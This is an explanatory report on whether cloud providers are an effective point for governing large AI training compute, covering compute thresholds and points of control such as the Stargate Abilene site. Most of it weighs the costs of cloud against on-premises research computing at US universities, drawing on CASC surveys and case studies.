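# Are Cloud Providers the Best Point for Governing Large AI Training Compute?

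## What is compute governance, and where can a rule take hold?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. People in the field call this power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. Governments already practise compute governance by restricting exports of advanced chips, paying for computing that academics could not afford, and attaching legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of arithmetic. These measures apply to different parties, and people disagree about which party is the right one to target. One candidate is the cloud provider, a company that owns many computers and rents them out over the internet.

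### Training runs and thresholds

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In a training run, a developer passes data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. For the largest models, this occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then uses the trained model to answer users, which is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run does. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for compute governance, reports that models give so many answers that inference takes up most AI computing overall.

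The size of a run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. There are two common ways to work out the total. Someone who knows the model can count roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its run took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing behind AI, gives the same figure. Someone who knows the hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, ten thousand H100s need about 29 days to reach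 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

Lawmakers have used those two numbers as training thresholds, amounts of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

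A compute threshold depends on accurate reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders can make only rough estimates. When Epoch AI inferred training compute from models' test scores and compared the results with known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Much of the interest in cloud providers and chips comes from this gap, since either might provide a second source for the compute figure.

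Compute thresholds also become outdated as training runs grow. In March 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counted three or four models above 10^25 FLOP; by mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33. OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was very large by 2023 standards. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could have done more than twenty runs of that size every month. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

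Training is only part of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds counts inference compute, although developers can substitute it for training compute. A capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. A developer can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or building on parts of an existing one. Any rule triggered by a training threshold has these weaknesses, whichever party must comply with it.

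### Why compute looks governable

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a building that can power it needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of land. Satellites can find most such buildings but cannot show what the machines inside are doing, and most data centres also run work unrelated to AI. To learn more, a regulator needs information from whoever operates the machines.

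Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm or a leaked set of weights, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Sastry and colleagues caution, however, that methods for measuring the compute used in a particular training run are not yet fully standard.

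The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When they wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, could build. A few large firms also dominated cloud computing, but less completely. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 34 per cent, Microsoft's at 21 and Google's at 11, but those shares cover all cloud business, from web hosting to payroll.

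Sastry and colleagues argue that, because of these properties, governments could use compute to see who is building what, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. They would prefer governments to act at the development stage because a finished model is hard to contain. A copy runs on comparatively little hardware, and thieves can steal the weights.

The same researchers acknowledge that compute governance has limits. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Some models that might be dangerous were never large. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which surpassed people at predicting how proteins fold using less than 10^23 FLOP. They also warn that close monitoring of compute could expose private data and give governments or large companies power they could abuse.

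The four properties can make a strong case for governing compute, but they help less than they seem to in choosing among cloud providers, chips and data centres. All four belong to the hardware, which passes through several hands. Concentration is greatest in manufacturing, while whoever holds a chip at a given time can exclude others from using it. A seller can count chips, but the operator has the record of how much work each chip has done.

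### One chip, four points of control

Many organisations can be involved in a single data centre. For example, the one in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI and the investment company SoftBank.

Nvidia designs the chips bound for Abilene, and TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia then sells them to Oracle, a software and cloud company, which committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for the site, TechSpot reported. The chip seller is the earliest point of control that matters here. A rule for chip sellers can determine who may buy the chips and require a record of where they go.

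The buildings where Oracle puts the chips belong to Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which raised $15 billion in debt and equity for the project, according to a press report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Crusoe runs the facility and Oracle leases it for 15 years, according to The Decoder. The data-centre site is therefore a separate point of control, where a rule would apply to the building, its power supply and its permits.

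Oracle owns the machines and rents their computing power to OpenAI, which makes Oracle the cloud provider. A rule on Oracle would concern its customer and what the customer does with the machines. OpenAI, the developer, is the last point of control, and the training thresholds of existing law already apply there. By November 2026 the site held about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. (An H100-equivalent expresses the power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.)

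One company can fill more than one of the four roles. Next door, Microsoft is fitting out an extension first planned for OpenAI and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the chips' owner and likely user. That would be self-supply, meaning that a developer trains on machines it or its parent company owns, with no independent provider in between. A developer can also be the site's tenant. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a whole 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). Such a developer needs a cloud provider only if someone else owns the chips.

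Pilz and Heim follow the industry in using "on-premises" for hardware that its owner uses, even when, despite the name, the hardware is in rented space. Renting out such space, with power, cooling and guards, is called colocation. If the customer rents the machines as well, the arrangement is cloud computing, which comes in more than one form.

| Arrangement | Who runs the building | Who owns the machines | Who controls the software |
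|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises, own building | The user | The user | The user |
| On-premises, rented space | A colocation company | The user | The user |
| Bare-metal rental | The provider or its landlord | The provider | The user, while the provider keeps the network |
| Managed cloud | The provider or its landlord | The provider | The provider runs a management layer beneath the user's programs |

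The last two rows matter for oversight because they differ in what the provider can easily observe. On a managed server, the provider's own software sits between the customer and the chip. On bare metal, the customer installs all the software, which makes some readings from inside the chip hard for the provider to collect. The provider still knows which machines it has rented out and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) covers these differences in detail.

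The US government's standard definition of cloud computing is not much help in classifying cases like Abilene. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a metered pool of resources that many customers share and can expand or shrink as needed, generally without knowing exactly where the machines are. Abilene, with a million H100-equivalents at a known address in Texas and one known user, fits that description poorly. It is closer to the paper's "private cloud", which is reserved for a single organisation, but that category also includes machines an organisation owns and keeps on its own premises. Here, "commercial cloud" means computing rented from a company that owns and operates the machines.

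### The argument for cloud providers, in five premises

Some US research institutions pay for the commercial cloud although machines of their own would cost less. The comparison is one of total cost of ownership, which takes in staff, power, space and maintenance as well as the purchase price. They pay the difference because the cloud meets needs that price does not capture. From there one could reason that computing gathers at cloud providers whatever it costs, and that rules on large AI training belong there too. Written out, the reasoning has five premises:

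1. Research institutions choose the commercial cloud although it costs more.
2. The developers of the largest models choose in the same way.
3. The compute that matters for large training runs therefore sits with cloud providers.
4. Cloud providers can see what matters in that compute, and can stop it.
5. Rules on chips and data centres do this less well.

The conclusion is that cloud providers are the more effective point of control.

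The premises need different evidence. Studies of academic cyberinfrastructure, the American term for the computers, storage, networks, software and staff that support research, bear only on premise 1. Premise 2 is an analogy between two kinds of buyer. Premise 3 could be true even if that analogy failed, because developers might rent for reasons of their own. In arguing that regulators should work through providers, Heim, Fist and colleagues cite the huge upfront cost of building data centres and economies of scale, and never mention the preferences of universities. Premise 3 could also be false while premise 2 was true, if the companies that own the clouds train large models themselves.

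Heim and colleagues also defend a version of premise 5, calling providers "a more precise and adaptable governance mechanism" than export controls on chips. But they offer their scheme as a complement to rules on developers. The five premises don't cover developers, so even if all five held, they would show only that cloud providers are a better point for regulation than chip sellers and data-centre sites. A rule placed directly on the developer might still work better.

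The argument also depends heavily on who counts as a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider", which they use to include firms such as Meta that mainly supply themselves. Under that definition, premise 3 is true almost by definition, because every training run happens on somebody's machines. But premise 4 becomes harder to defend, since they concede that a provider and a developer inside one company have a motive to collude. If a cloud provider is instead an outside company that rents out its machines, premise 3 is open to question. "Hyperscaler" doesn't match this narrower sense, because it refers to the largest data-centre companies, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Meta is not a major cloud company.

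### Six tests of "more effective"

A rule can be effective in one respect and useless in another, so the comparison needs several tests.

Coverage is the share of the relevant compute that a rule at a given point reaches. The difficulty is deciding which compute is relevant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Developers also don't use all of their compute for training. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore own a large share of the world's AI chips but host few of the training runs that cross a threshold.

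Visibility is what the party at that point can learn about who the user is, how much compute they use, and whether the work is training. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which already apply to banks, concern visibility because they require a company to verify who a customer is and sometimes what the service is for.

Seeing a run is of limited use without the power to refuse, slow down or cut off the compute. Timing matters a lot because a seller's natural moment to refuse is before delivery, while an operator can still intervene halfway through a run.

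A fourth test is how hard a rule is to evade. A developer might split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the total, much as money launderers split deposits. It might also smuggle chips or supply its own compute. Almost any rule can be evaded, so difficulty here means how much money, time and performance the developer would lose by evading it.

Jurisdiction is whether the government that writes the rule has legal authority over the party, the building or the chip. An American company can run a data centre in Europe for a customer in Asia, and the laws of all three places may apply and sometimes conflict.

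The last test is how much a rule burdens legitimate users through expense, delay, lost privacy and exposed trade secrets. This test tends to conflict with the others, because the easiest way to catch more cases is to inspect everyone. A duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP affects a handful of very rich companies, while a duty to check every customer who rents a graphics processor would also affect a doctoral student who needs one for a weekend.

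## Is on-premises computing cheaper for a university than the cloud?

Premise 1 holds only if research institutions would spend less on their own machines than on the commercial cloud. Much of the published evidence comes from a group of American researchers, centred on Indiana University, who estimate that the cloud costs about three times as much as owning. That ratio is credible for the busy supercomputer they measured, but they counted only the work done by its CPUs. For AI chips, the comparison varies a great deal between cloud providers.

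### How the comparison works

Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, give the method in its current form. The cost of owning a machine over its life has five parts:

on-premises cost = purchase + maintenance + system administrators' pay + power + space

Power is the machine's average draw, multiplied by a factor for cooling and other overheads, by the price of electricity and by the length of the period. Space is the rent for the racks. The cloud side is simpler:

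cloud cost = hours used × hourly price

If the cloud cost divided by the on-premises cost is above 1, owning is cheaper. A ratio of 3 means the cloud would cost three times as much. The researchers call this ratio a proxy for return on investment because a university doesn't sell computing time, so the cloud bill it avoids takes the place of income.

The hourly price is the hard part because the analyst has to find a rentable machine that resembles the owned one and then choose among several prices for it. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Customers who reserve a machine for one or three years pay less per hour. Spot machines, which are the provider's spare capacity, are usually the cheapest, but the provider can take them back at short notice (two minutes in Amazon's case).

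### What the Indiana group found

Stewart, Hancock and colleagues, in *Return on Investment for three cyberinfrastructure facilities*, applied the method in 2018 to Big Red II, a supercomputer that Indiana University had bought for its own researchers. From mid-2013 to the end of 2017, the machine delivered about 638 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). The university spent $10.1 million in all, including $7.5 million on the machine itself. The same core-hours from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would have cost $24.9 million at the three-year reserved price and $37.6 million at the one-year price, or 2.5 to 3.7 times what the university spent. The university paid 1.6 cents per core-hour, and Amazon would have charged 3.9 to 5.9 cents.

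Several of the group's choices favoured the cloud. They used Amazon's February 2018 prices for the whole period, although Amazon had charged more in earlier years. They did not account for Big Red II's fast internal network, without which many jobs would have taken longer. They also left out the work of the machine's 676 graphics processors (GPUs), which would have added $10.2 million to the Amazon bill. They say including it raises the ratio to between 3.1 and 4.2, but their own figures give 3.5 to 4.7. On the other hand, they used published prices, and a customer with tens of millions of dollars to spend could presumably have negotiated lower ones.

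The same paper covers Jetstream, a cloud for researchers that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds and universities run. Jetstream cost $2.6 million a year, including user support and management. Amazon would have charged $5.1 million for similar machines with a one-year commitment, or $8.0 million on demand. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times Jetstream's cost, depending on the pricing plan.

Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, examined XSEDE, an NSF programme that supported the national supercomputers and their users. They estimated that buying its services on the open market would have cost 1.87 times as much on cautious assumptions and 3.24 times as much on their best estimate. Those services included training, consulting, a help desk and the review of applications for computer time, but not the computer time. The result is therefore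 evidence that universities provide support services cheaply, and has little bearing on the price of computing. Some of the valuations are also uncertain. The best estimate assumes, for example, that each software download saved an hour of work worth $250.

In 2025 Snapp-Childs and colleagues wrote of the 2018 finding that "This conclusion holds today." They presented no new data, so the claim rests on their judgement as experienced operators. They also have a stake in the answer, because all five work at universities that run such facilities. Hancock's grants include the one for Jetstream, and Towns's include those for XSEDE. They disclose the funding, and the 2018 paper prints its formulas and main inputs, so a sceptic can redo the calculation with other prices.

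### How busy the machine has to be

An owned machine costs nearly the same whether it is working or idle, while an on-demand cloud customer can stop paying when the work is done. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) puts the purchase, power and maintenance of a single GPU at $0.78 an hour if it runs constantly, which becomes $1.11 per useful hour if it works 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose a cluster costs $1 million a year to own and can supply a million hours of computing. Researchers use 900,000 of those hours, for which the cloud would charge $3 million, or three times as much. At the same hourly rate, 300,000 hours in the cloud would cost $1 million, about the same as owning the cluster. Renting therefore becomes cheaper once use drops below about 30 per cent of capacity, which is the original 90 per cent divided by the cost ratio of 3. The true figure is slightly lower because an idle machine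 draws less power.

Big Red II was far from that point. Stewart and colleagues report that Indiana University's systems generally run at more than 80 per cent of capacity, and they calculate that the machine had paid for itself against Amazon's reserved prices after one to two years of normal use. This calculation slightly understates the cloud's cost because it multiplies the reserved price only by the hours that researchers used. A customer who reserves a machine also pays for its idle hours, and so carries much the same risk from low use as an owner.

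Other estimates of the break-even point differ widely. Grossman, Greenway and colleagues (2012), in *The Design of a Community Science Cloud*, found that their research cloud was cheaper than Amazon only at about 80 per cent "efficiency", by which they seem to mean use. For AI hardware, Rogers (2025), in *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments*, cites a threshold of 33 per cent, from an earlier report by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation. A threshold of 80 per cent implies that the cloud charges 1.25 times what a fully used machine costs to own, while a threshold of 33 per cent implies that it charges 3 times as much. The price cuts in Rogers's title would raise the 33 per cent threshold.

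Researchers at Indiana use the university's supercomputers free of charge. If they had to pay Amazon by the hour, they would probably use fewer hours, and the cloud bill would be less than $24.9 million. The group ask whether a third less spending on computing would have produced as much research, and admit that they know of no good way to find out. They do expect that moving to the cloud would force the university to ration computing. If it did, some of any saving would come from doing less research.

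### Discounts, data transfer and staff

Stewart and colleagues reject spot prices for Indiana because jobs there can run for two weeks, often without saving intermediate results, and an interruption would destroy the work. The cost gap between the cloud and on-premises computing is smaller for jobs that can survive interruption. They cite a test in which Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, used over 15 million hours of Amazon's spot capacity. Fermilab paid about 1.4 cents per core-hour, against an estimated 0.9 cents in its own data centre. The cloud therefore cost about 1.6 times as much, although the margins of error on the two figures mean the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3.

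*Total cost of ownership and evaluation of Google cloud resources* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) gives a much more detailed cloud bill. The collaboration, which runs an experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, operated a computing site in Google's cloud for 15 months from July 2022, alongside the ordinary sites that process its data. The site used spot machines, and Google interrupted only 1 to 2 per cent of the work. At list price, computing made up 28 per cent of the total cost, storage 20 per cent, and fees for moving data out of Google's cloud 46 per cent.

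Those fees are easy to run up by accident. Google charged nothing for data coming in, but its list price for data going out was $45 to $85 per terabyte. ATLAS had planned to send out at most 0.7 petabytes a month. In November 2022, other ATLAS sites fetched about 4 petabytes from Google, which would cost at least $180,000 at list price. The physicists then changed their settings so that other sites fetched data from elsewhere, and the traffic fell by more than 90%.

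However, ATLAS negotiated a flat fee of about $57,000 a month, which it estimates bought three to four times as much as the same money would have at list prices. A discount that large would eliminate most or all of Big Red II's advantage. It is unclear whether a university could get such a discount on top of reserved prices, or keep it. ATLAS used more than it had forecast and warns that its next contract may cost more.

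ATLAS deliberately avoids comparing its Google site with sites owned by its member institutions, because their costs vary by country and some universities don't pay directly for their own electricity. People who run the largest of those sites commonly think the cloud is more expensive, but some may have been thinking of dedicated machines rather than spot ones. The study includes one case where renting is clearly better, because no university would buy 100,000 cores for one day's work. ATLAS raised its Google site to that size for a day and finished a simulation that usually took eight to ten days, for about $23,000 of computing at list price.

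Staff costs are harder to compare. Snapp-Childs and colleagues argue that the cloud sometimes hides costs instead of cutting them. If a university lays off its computing staff and sends researchers to the cloud, people in the laboratories end up doing the support work less efficiently, and their time doesn't appear in the computing budget. ATLAS's Google site needed only a fraction of one person's time, whereas one of its largest permanent sites needs about ten people. But those ten do much more than maintain hardware, and some site managers thought that a move to the cloud would eliminate few jobs.

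If a university needs the same support staff either way, including their cost brings the ratio closer to 1 but doesn't change the dollars saved. In the earlier example, adding $500,000 to each side gives $3.5 million against $1.5 million, which lowers the ratio from 3 to 2.3. The adjustment could be large, because the only staff the Indiana formula includes are system administrators. *Models for Sustainability and Strategic Advancement of Institutional Research Computing and Data* (2026), from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), an association of more than 110 American institutions, describes staff as the largest component of research-computing budgets.

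### Does the gap hold for AI chips?

Universities now pay more to own AI hardware. CASC reports rising prices for GPUs, shortages of memory and flash storage, and expensive upgrades to power and cooling. It finds that even well-funded institutions struggle to replace machines on schedule. CASC still says the cloud costs more to use, but it gives no figures.

Wise (2026), in *Building University Technological Infrastructure to Support AI*, reports that once demand is steady around the clock, on-campus AI infrastructure typically costs one-third to one-half as much as equivalent cloud services, which makes the cloud two to three times as expensive. This closely matches the older results, but Wise doesn't show how the figure was calculated, and the paper comes from the University of Florida, which owns more than 1,500 GPUs and shares them with other institutions.

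Other campus figures cover only one side of the comparison. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page values 810,100 GPU-hours on a university cluster at $2.7 million in public cloud rates, or about $3.33 an hour. The university warns there that this is not a saving, because the figure ignores cloud discounts and the university's own spending on staff, power and cooling. *Towards Experiment Execution in Support of Community Benchmark Workflows for HPC* (2025) gives about $4.18 per GPU-hour for a cluster in Amazon's cloud but leaves open whether an owned cluster would have been cheaper. Campus price lists are no better guide. Duke University School of Medicine charges $3.50 per GPU-hour for its own machines, while Oakland University's *Matilda HPC Cluster Rates 2025-FY26* lists a rate of 17 cents. Differences in chips, subsidies and accounting could all contribute to this twentyfold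 gap.

Published prices allow a rough estimate of the hourly cost of owning an H100. In TechRadar's *The hidden mathematics of AI*, an infrastructure director at the technology company Speechmatics puts the purchase price of an H100 and its share of the other hardware at $30,000 to $35,000. Spread over three years, the higher figure is $1.33 an hour. At Big Red II, the purchase was about three-quarters of the total cost, which would make the full cost of an H100 about $1.80 an hour. One ATLAS site manager put hardware at only a third of the cost of running a site, which would make the full cost $4.00 an hour. The lower estimate is probably closer for AI chips, because they cost so much compared with the staff and power needed to run them.

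*AquiLLM* (2026) reports that renting an H100 in September 2026 cost $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist GPU clouds and $7 to $11 at hyperscalers. A 2026 price comparison by IntuitionLabs lists each of the three largest clouds' on-demand prices for servers with eight H100s. Dividing the hourly cost of owning a chip by the hourly rental price gives the share of the time the chip must be in use for owning to be cheaper.

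| On-demand rental | Price per H100-hour | Busy time needed if owning costs $1.80 | Busy time needed if owning costs $4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist cloud, low end (*AquiLLM*) | $2.00 | 90% | Renting always cheaper |
| Specialist cloud, high end (*AquiLLM*) | $3.50 | 51% | Renting always cheaper |
| Amazon (IntuitionLabs) | $6.88 | 26% | 58% |
| Google (IntuitionLabs) | $11.06 | 16% | 36% |
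| Microsoft (IntuitionLabs) | $12.29 | 15% | 33% |

On both estimates of the cost of owning, a university that keeps its chips as busy as Indiana kept its supercomputers would save money by owning them rather than paying Amazon, Google or Microsoft on demand. Compared with renting from the specialist providers, it would save a little or lose money. If the chips stay useful for five years instead of three, both estimates fall by 40 per cent, and on the lower one, owning is cheaper than the cheapest specialist at 54 per cent use.

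Long contracts also narrow the gap. According to IntuitionLabs, a three-year commitment lowers Google's price to $4.86 per H100-hour, 2.7 times the lower estimate of the cost of owning and 1.2 times the higher. Contract prices also change quickly. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by IntuitionLabs. Compared with the lower ownership estimate of $1.80 an hour, renting was slightly cheaper in October and about 30 per cent more expensive in March.

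## Do US universities prefer the commercial cloud, and why do some pay more for it?

Most American universities with research computing centres do not prefer the commercial cloud. They do most of their research computing on their own machines and rent for particular jobs. Premise 1 is therefore wrong as a general statement about research institutions. However, some universities and researchers knowingly pay more to rent because they get something in return.

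Independent evidence on this is scarce. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper on costs, notes that surveys by cloud vendors are easy to find but "essentially advertisements". The main alternative is a pair of surveys by CASC, the association of academic computing centres. Craig Stewart of Indiana University co-wrote both the surveys and the cost comparisons, so they are not fully independent of each other.

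### What computing centres told CASC

For *Cloud and on-premises data center usage*, Chalker, Hillegas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 53 institutions, 48 of them American, between November 2019 and January 2020. At 83 per cent of the institutions, researchers mainly used on-premises machines for high-performance computing (HPC), which runs large calculations across many linked processors. Another 13 per cent offered a mix of their own machines and the commercial cloud. Cloud use was more common for storage, with 62 per cent relying only on their own storage and 30 per cent using both.

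Thirty-four of the 53 respondents thought their own machines were better value for money for most or all of their HPC work, and none thought the cloud was. Twenty-three had assessed cloud HPC and found it too expensive. Seven had not yet assessed it, and 19 others planned to try it in pilot projects.

Many respondents still saw some use for the cloud. Chalker and colleagues report that only three institutions found cloud HPC a better fit for some of their work. That seems too low, because 14 of the 28 fairly large centres, those with between 10,000 and 100,000 processor cores, chose an answer saying that their own machines were better value for most tasks but that the cloud suited other tasks better.

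Respondents to the survey by Chalker and colleagues were self-selected. The survey was advertised at a supercomputing conference and on mailing lists for people who work in research computing. People started 101 responses to its 49 questions and finished 60, of which 34 came from CASC members. A college that had closed its cluster, or never had one, probably had nobody on those lists. Those who did answer were often judging the value of their own work.

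All of this biases the result towards on-premises computing, so the 83 per cent is not an estimate for all American higher education. It is a better guide to where the computing happens, because the missing institutions are probably small and do little of it.

A year later, *Results from a second longitudinal survey of academic research computing* (Broude Geva, Chalker and colleagues, 2021) again found that most institutions preferred on-premises computing. A small number had begun to report using the commercial cloud for routine work rather than trials. The researchers tried to reach a wider group this time by also writing to associations of tribal colleges and minority-serving institutions and to supercomputing groups in Europe (*Survey form and methods for second CASC survey of academic research computing*). But CASC members sent 52 of the 71 responses, a larger proportion than in 2020.

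### Where the finding about autonomy comes from

The 2021 survey is also the source of the idea that universities rent because autonomy and constant availability matter more to them than cost. Snapp-Childs and colleagues report 69 responses on why institutions bought commercial cloud services for research. The most common reason was to experiment and find out whether the cloud was useful. Three other reasons were much less common, with similar frequency among them: "cloud-native capabilities", "autonomy for researchers to make their own choices" and the need for something that is always on. Ten institutions said they used the cloud to save money in at least some circumstances.

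Snapp-Childs and colleagues reasonably conclude that respondents bought cloud services for mainly functional reasons, but this does not show that autonomy outweighs cost. Respondents were explaining whatever cloud services they bought, however few, and most still preferred their own machines overall. Snapp-Childs and colleagues describe no question about how much more an institution would pay for autonomy, and they do not report how many respondents cited it as a reason. The leading reason, experimentation, is also weak evidence of preference, since an institution that is trying out a service has not yet chosen it.

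The ten institutions that rented to save money may not contradict the 2020 survey, in which nobody had found that cloud HPC saved money. The 2020 question was about HPC, while the ten may have had other work in mind, or only an occasional job. In *Comments on Return on Investment for Academic Research Computing and Data Support*, Sill (2021), who co-wrote both surveys, told a federal working group that the commercial cloud had definite uses, mostly not driven by cost, and that few institutions had explored it on a large scale.

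### Which reasons involve paying more?

In the first version of their paper, Snapp-Childs and colleagues list the situations in which it makes sense for a university to rent cloud computing alongside its own machines. A few researchers may need an unusual system. Some data, such as health records, come with legal rules on storage and access. Demand may come in bursts, and some software runs only on cloud services. A very small institution may be unable to hire and keep the staff a cluster needs.

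Several of these reasons are about cost after all, because they concern machines that would sit idle most of the time if a university owned them. A biologist might need a computer with a very large memory for one month a year, when nobody else on campus needs one at all. Even at three times the hourly cost of owning, renting for that month costs a quarter as much as owning the machine all year. The same arithmetic applies to bursts of demand.

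Small colleges can also save money by using the cloud. Snapp-Childs and colleagues put the annual cost of one entry-level research-computing employee at roughly $100,000. A college whose researchers would use $30,000 of cloud time a year therefore spends less by renting than by hiring someone to run its own machines, even if the cloud costs more per hour.

A campus cluster typically starts a job when its turn comes and stops it at a time limit, so it doesn't suit a database or website that has to respond at any hour. A rented machine can run indefinitely, but *MorphoCloud* (2025) points out that commercial providers charge by the minute even when it sits idle. Hourly rental is most expensive for machines that run all the time, so a university that rents one this way is probably paying for constant availability. The need may be growing, since CASC lists the cost of keeping language-model services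 permanently available among the new pressures on university computing budgets.

A customer might also pay extra for autonomy. Researchers can choose the operating system, software versions and job limits on a machine they rent, whereas administrators make those choices on a shared cluster. Cloud-native software is a harder constraint because it relies on a provider's own databases and other services, so moving it to a campus cluster would mean rewriting part of it.

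Regulated data can be a reason to use the cloud or to avoid it. In 2015, *Research Computing in the Cloud*, by Almes, Anderson and colleagues, listed sensitive and restricted data among the needs that set research computing apart. Universities were then still working out which research services the cloud could handle. Ten years later, Snapp-Childs and colleagues cited regulated data as a reason to rent cloud computing. But the Alliance Researcher Council, a panel of researchers attached to Canada's national research-computing body, found that users of commercial clouds shared concerns about privacy and security.

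Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, gives the plainest statement that the commercial cloud can be worth its extra cost. *Cloudy with a Chance of Science*, the lab's guidance for staff, lists immediate access, the newest hardware and nearly unlimited scale among the advantages that it calls "a good justification for the additional cost". The team that wrote it also manages the lab's contracts with Amazon and Google. The guidance gives no figures on how many researchers agree.

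Researchers can also get these functions from a non-commercial cloud. Jetstream, a publicly funded American research cloud, lets researchers run their own virtual machines for free. *MorphoCloud* warns that this removes only the cost, because users still have to set up and maintain the machines, and teaching-focused colleges rarely have a system administrator to do it. The paper's solution is a service on Jetstream that lets people who study the shapes of organisms start a ready-made machine with one click.

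### How one research group moved to Amazon

Sutherland, Paine and Lee (2024), in *'The Cloud is Not Not IT'*, show how a research group can end up renting from the commercial cloud. They followed a cosmology group at the University of Washington from 2013 to 2022, with some breaks. They sat in on meetings, read messages and interviewed 12 people, most of them more than once. The group, made up of a principal investigator, a research scientist and three or four doctoral students, looks for extremely faint signals from the period when the first stars formed. Most of its computing is small tests. The researchers in the group run one, discuss the plots and decide what to run next.

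For years the group ran its larger jobs on another university's cluster, which several laboratories shared. A student from another laboratory once bypassed the scheduler, the program that queues jobs, because it would not allocate the memory his analysis needed, and the laboratories had to meet about it. Two air-conditioning failures also destroyed a disk, and with it almost all the data that one student had processed.

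Sutherland and colleagues say the group moved mainly because it lost its cluster, not because of these problems. The cluster's funded life had ended, and the laboratory that housed it took it apart while a student was trying to finish the last analysis for her dissertation. The cosmologists couldn't get a replacement through their grants. Amazon was offering free credits, which let them start before they had to pay, and they were also attracted by what they had heard about the cloud. Sutherland and colleagues don't describe comparing the price of renting with the price of a new cluster.

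After the group moved to the cloud, the students liked not having to queue or compete for time, and they could run one test soon after another. One, called Lillian in the study, contrasted Amazon with a university cluster where a job could wait two days in the queue. The principal investigator was glad to no longer be responsible for a cluster, saying "the last thing I want is to have a cluster". Institutions mentioned much the same autonomy to CASC, but for this group it was more a reason to stay on the cloud than to move there.

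Members of the group left large machines running by accident and paid unexpected fees for taking data out of long-term storage too soon. Someone found the group's access key online and used it to start a large number of machines, presumably to mine Bitcoin. Lillian said she had wasted enough money to become "desensitized" to it.

She also worked out when a higher price was worth paying. For long runs covering around 60 observations, she used Amazon's cheap spot machines and restarted any that Amazon took back. For a four-hour test, she paid full price because an interruption slowed her down too much. She knowingly paid more, but the cheaper option she turned down was also Amazon's.

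Rented computing still needed maintenance. Lillian had to learn the system, prepare standard set-ups for the others and rebuild them when Amazon changed its software. The groups she was referred to for advice told her they had tried the cloud and given up. Amazon's paid support was too expensive. Meanwhile, the cosmologists kept using desktop computers for the smallest tests and institutional clusters for some other projects.

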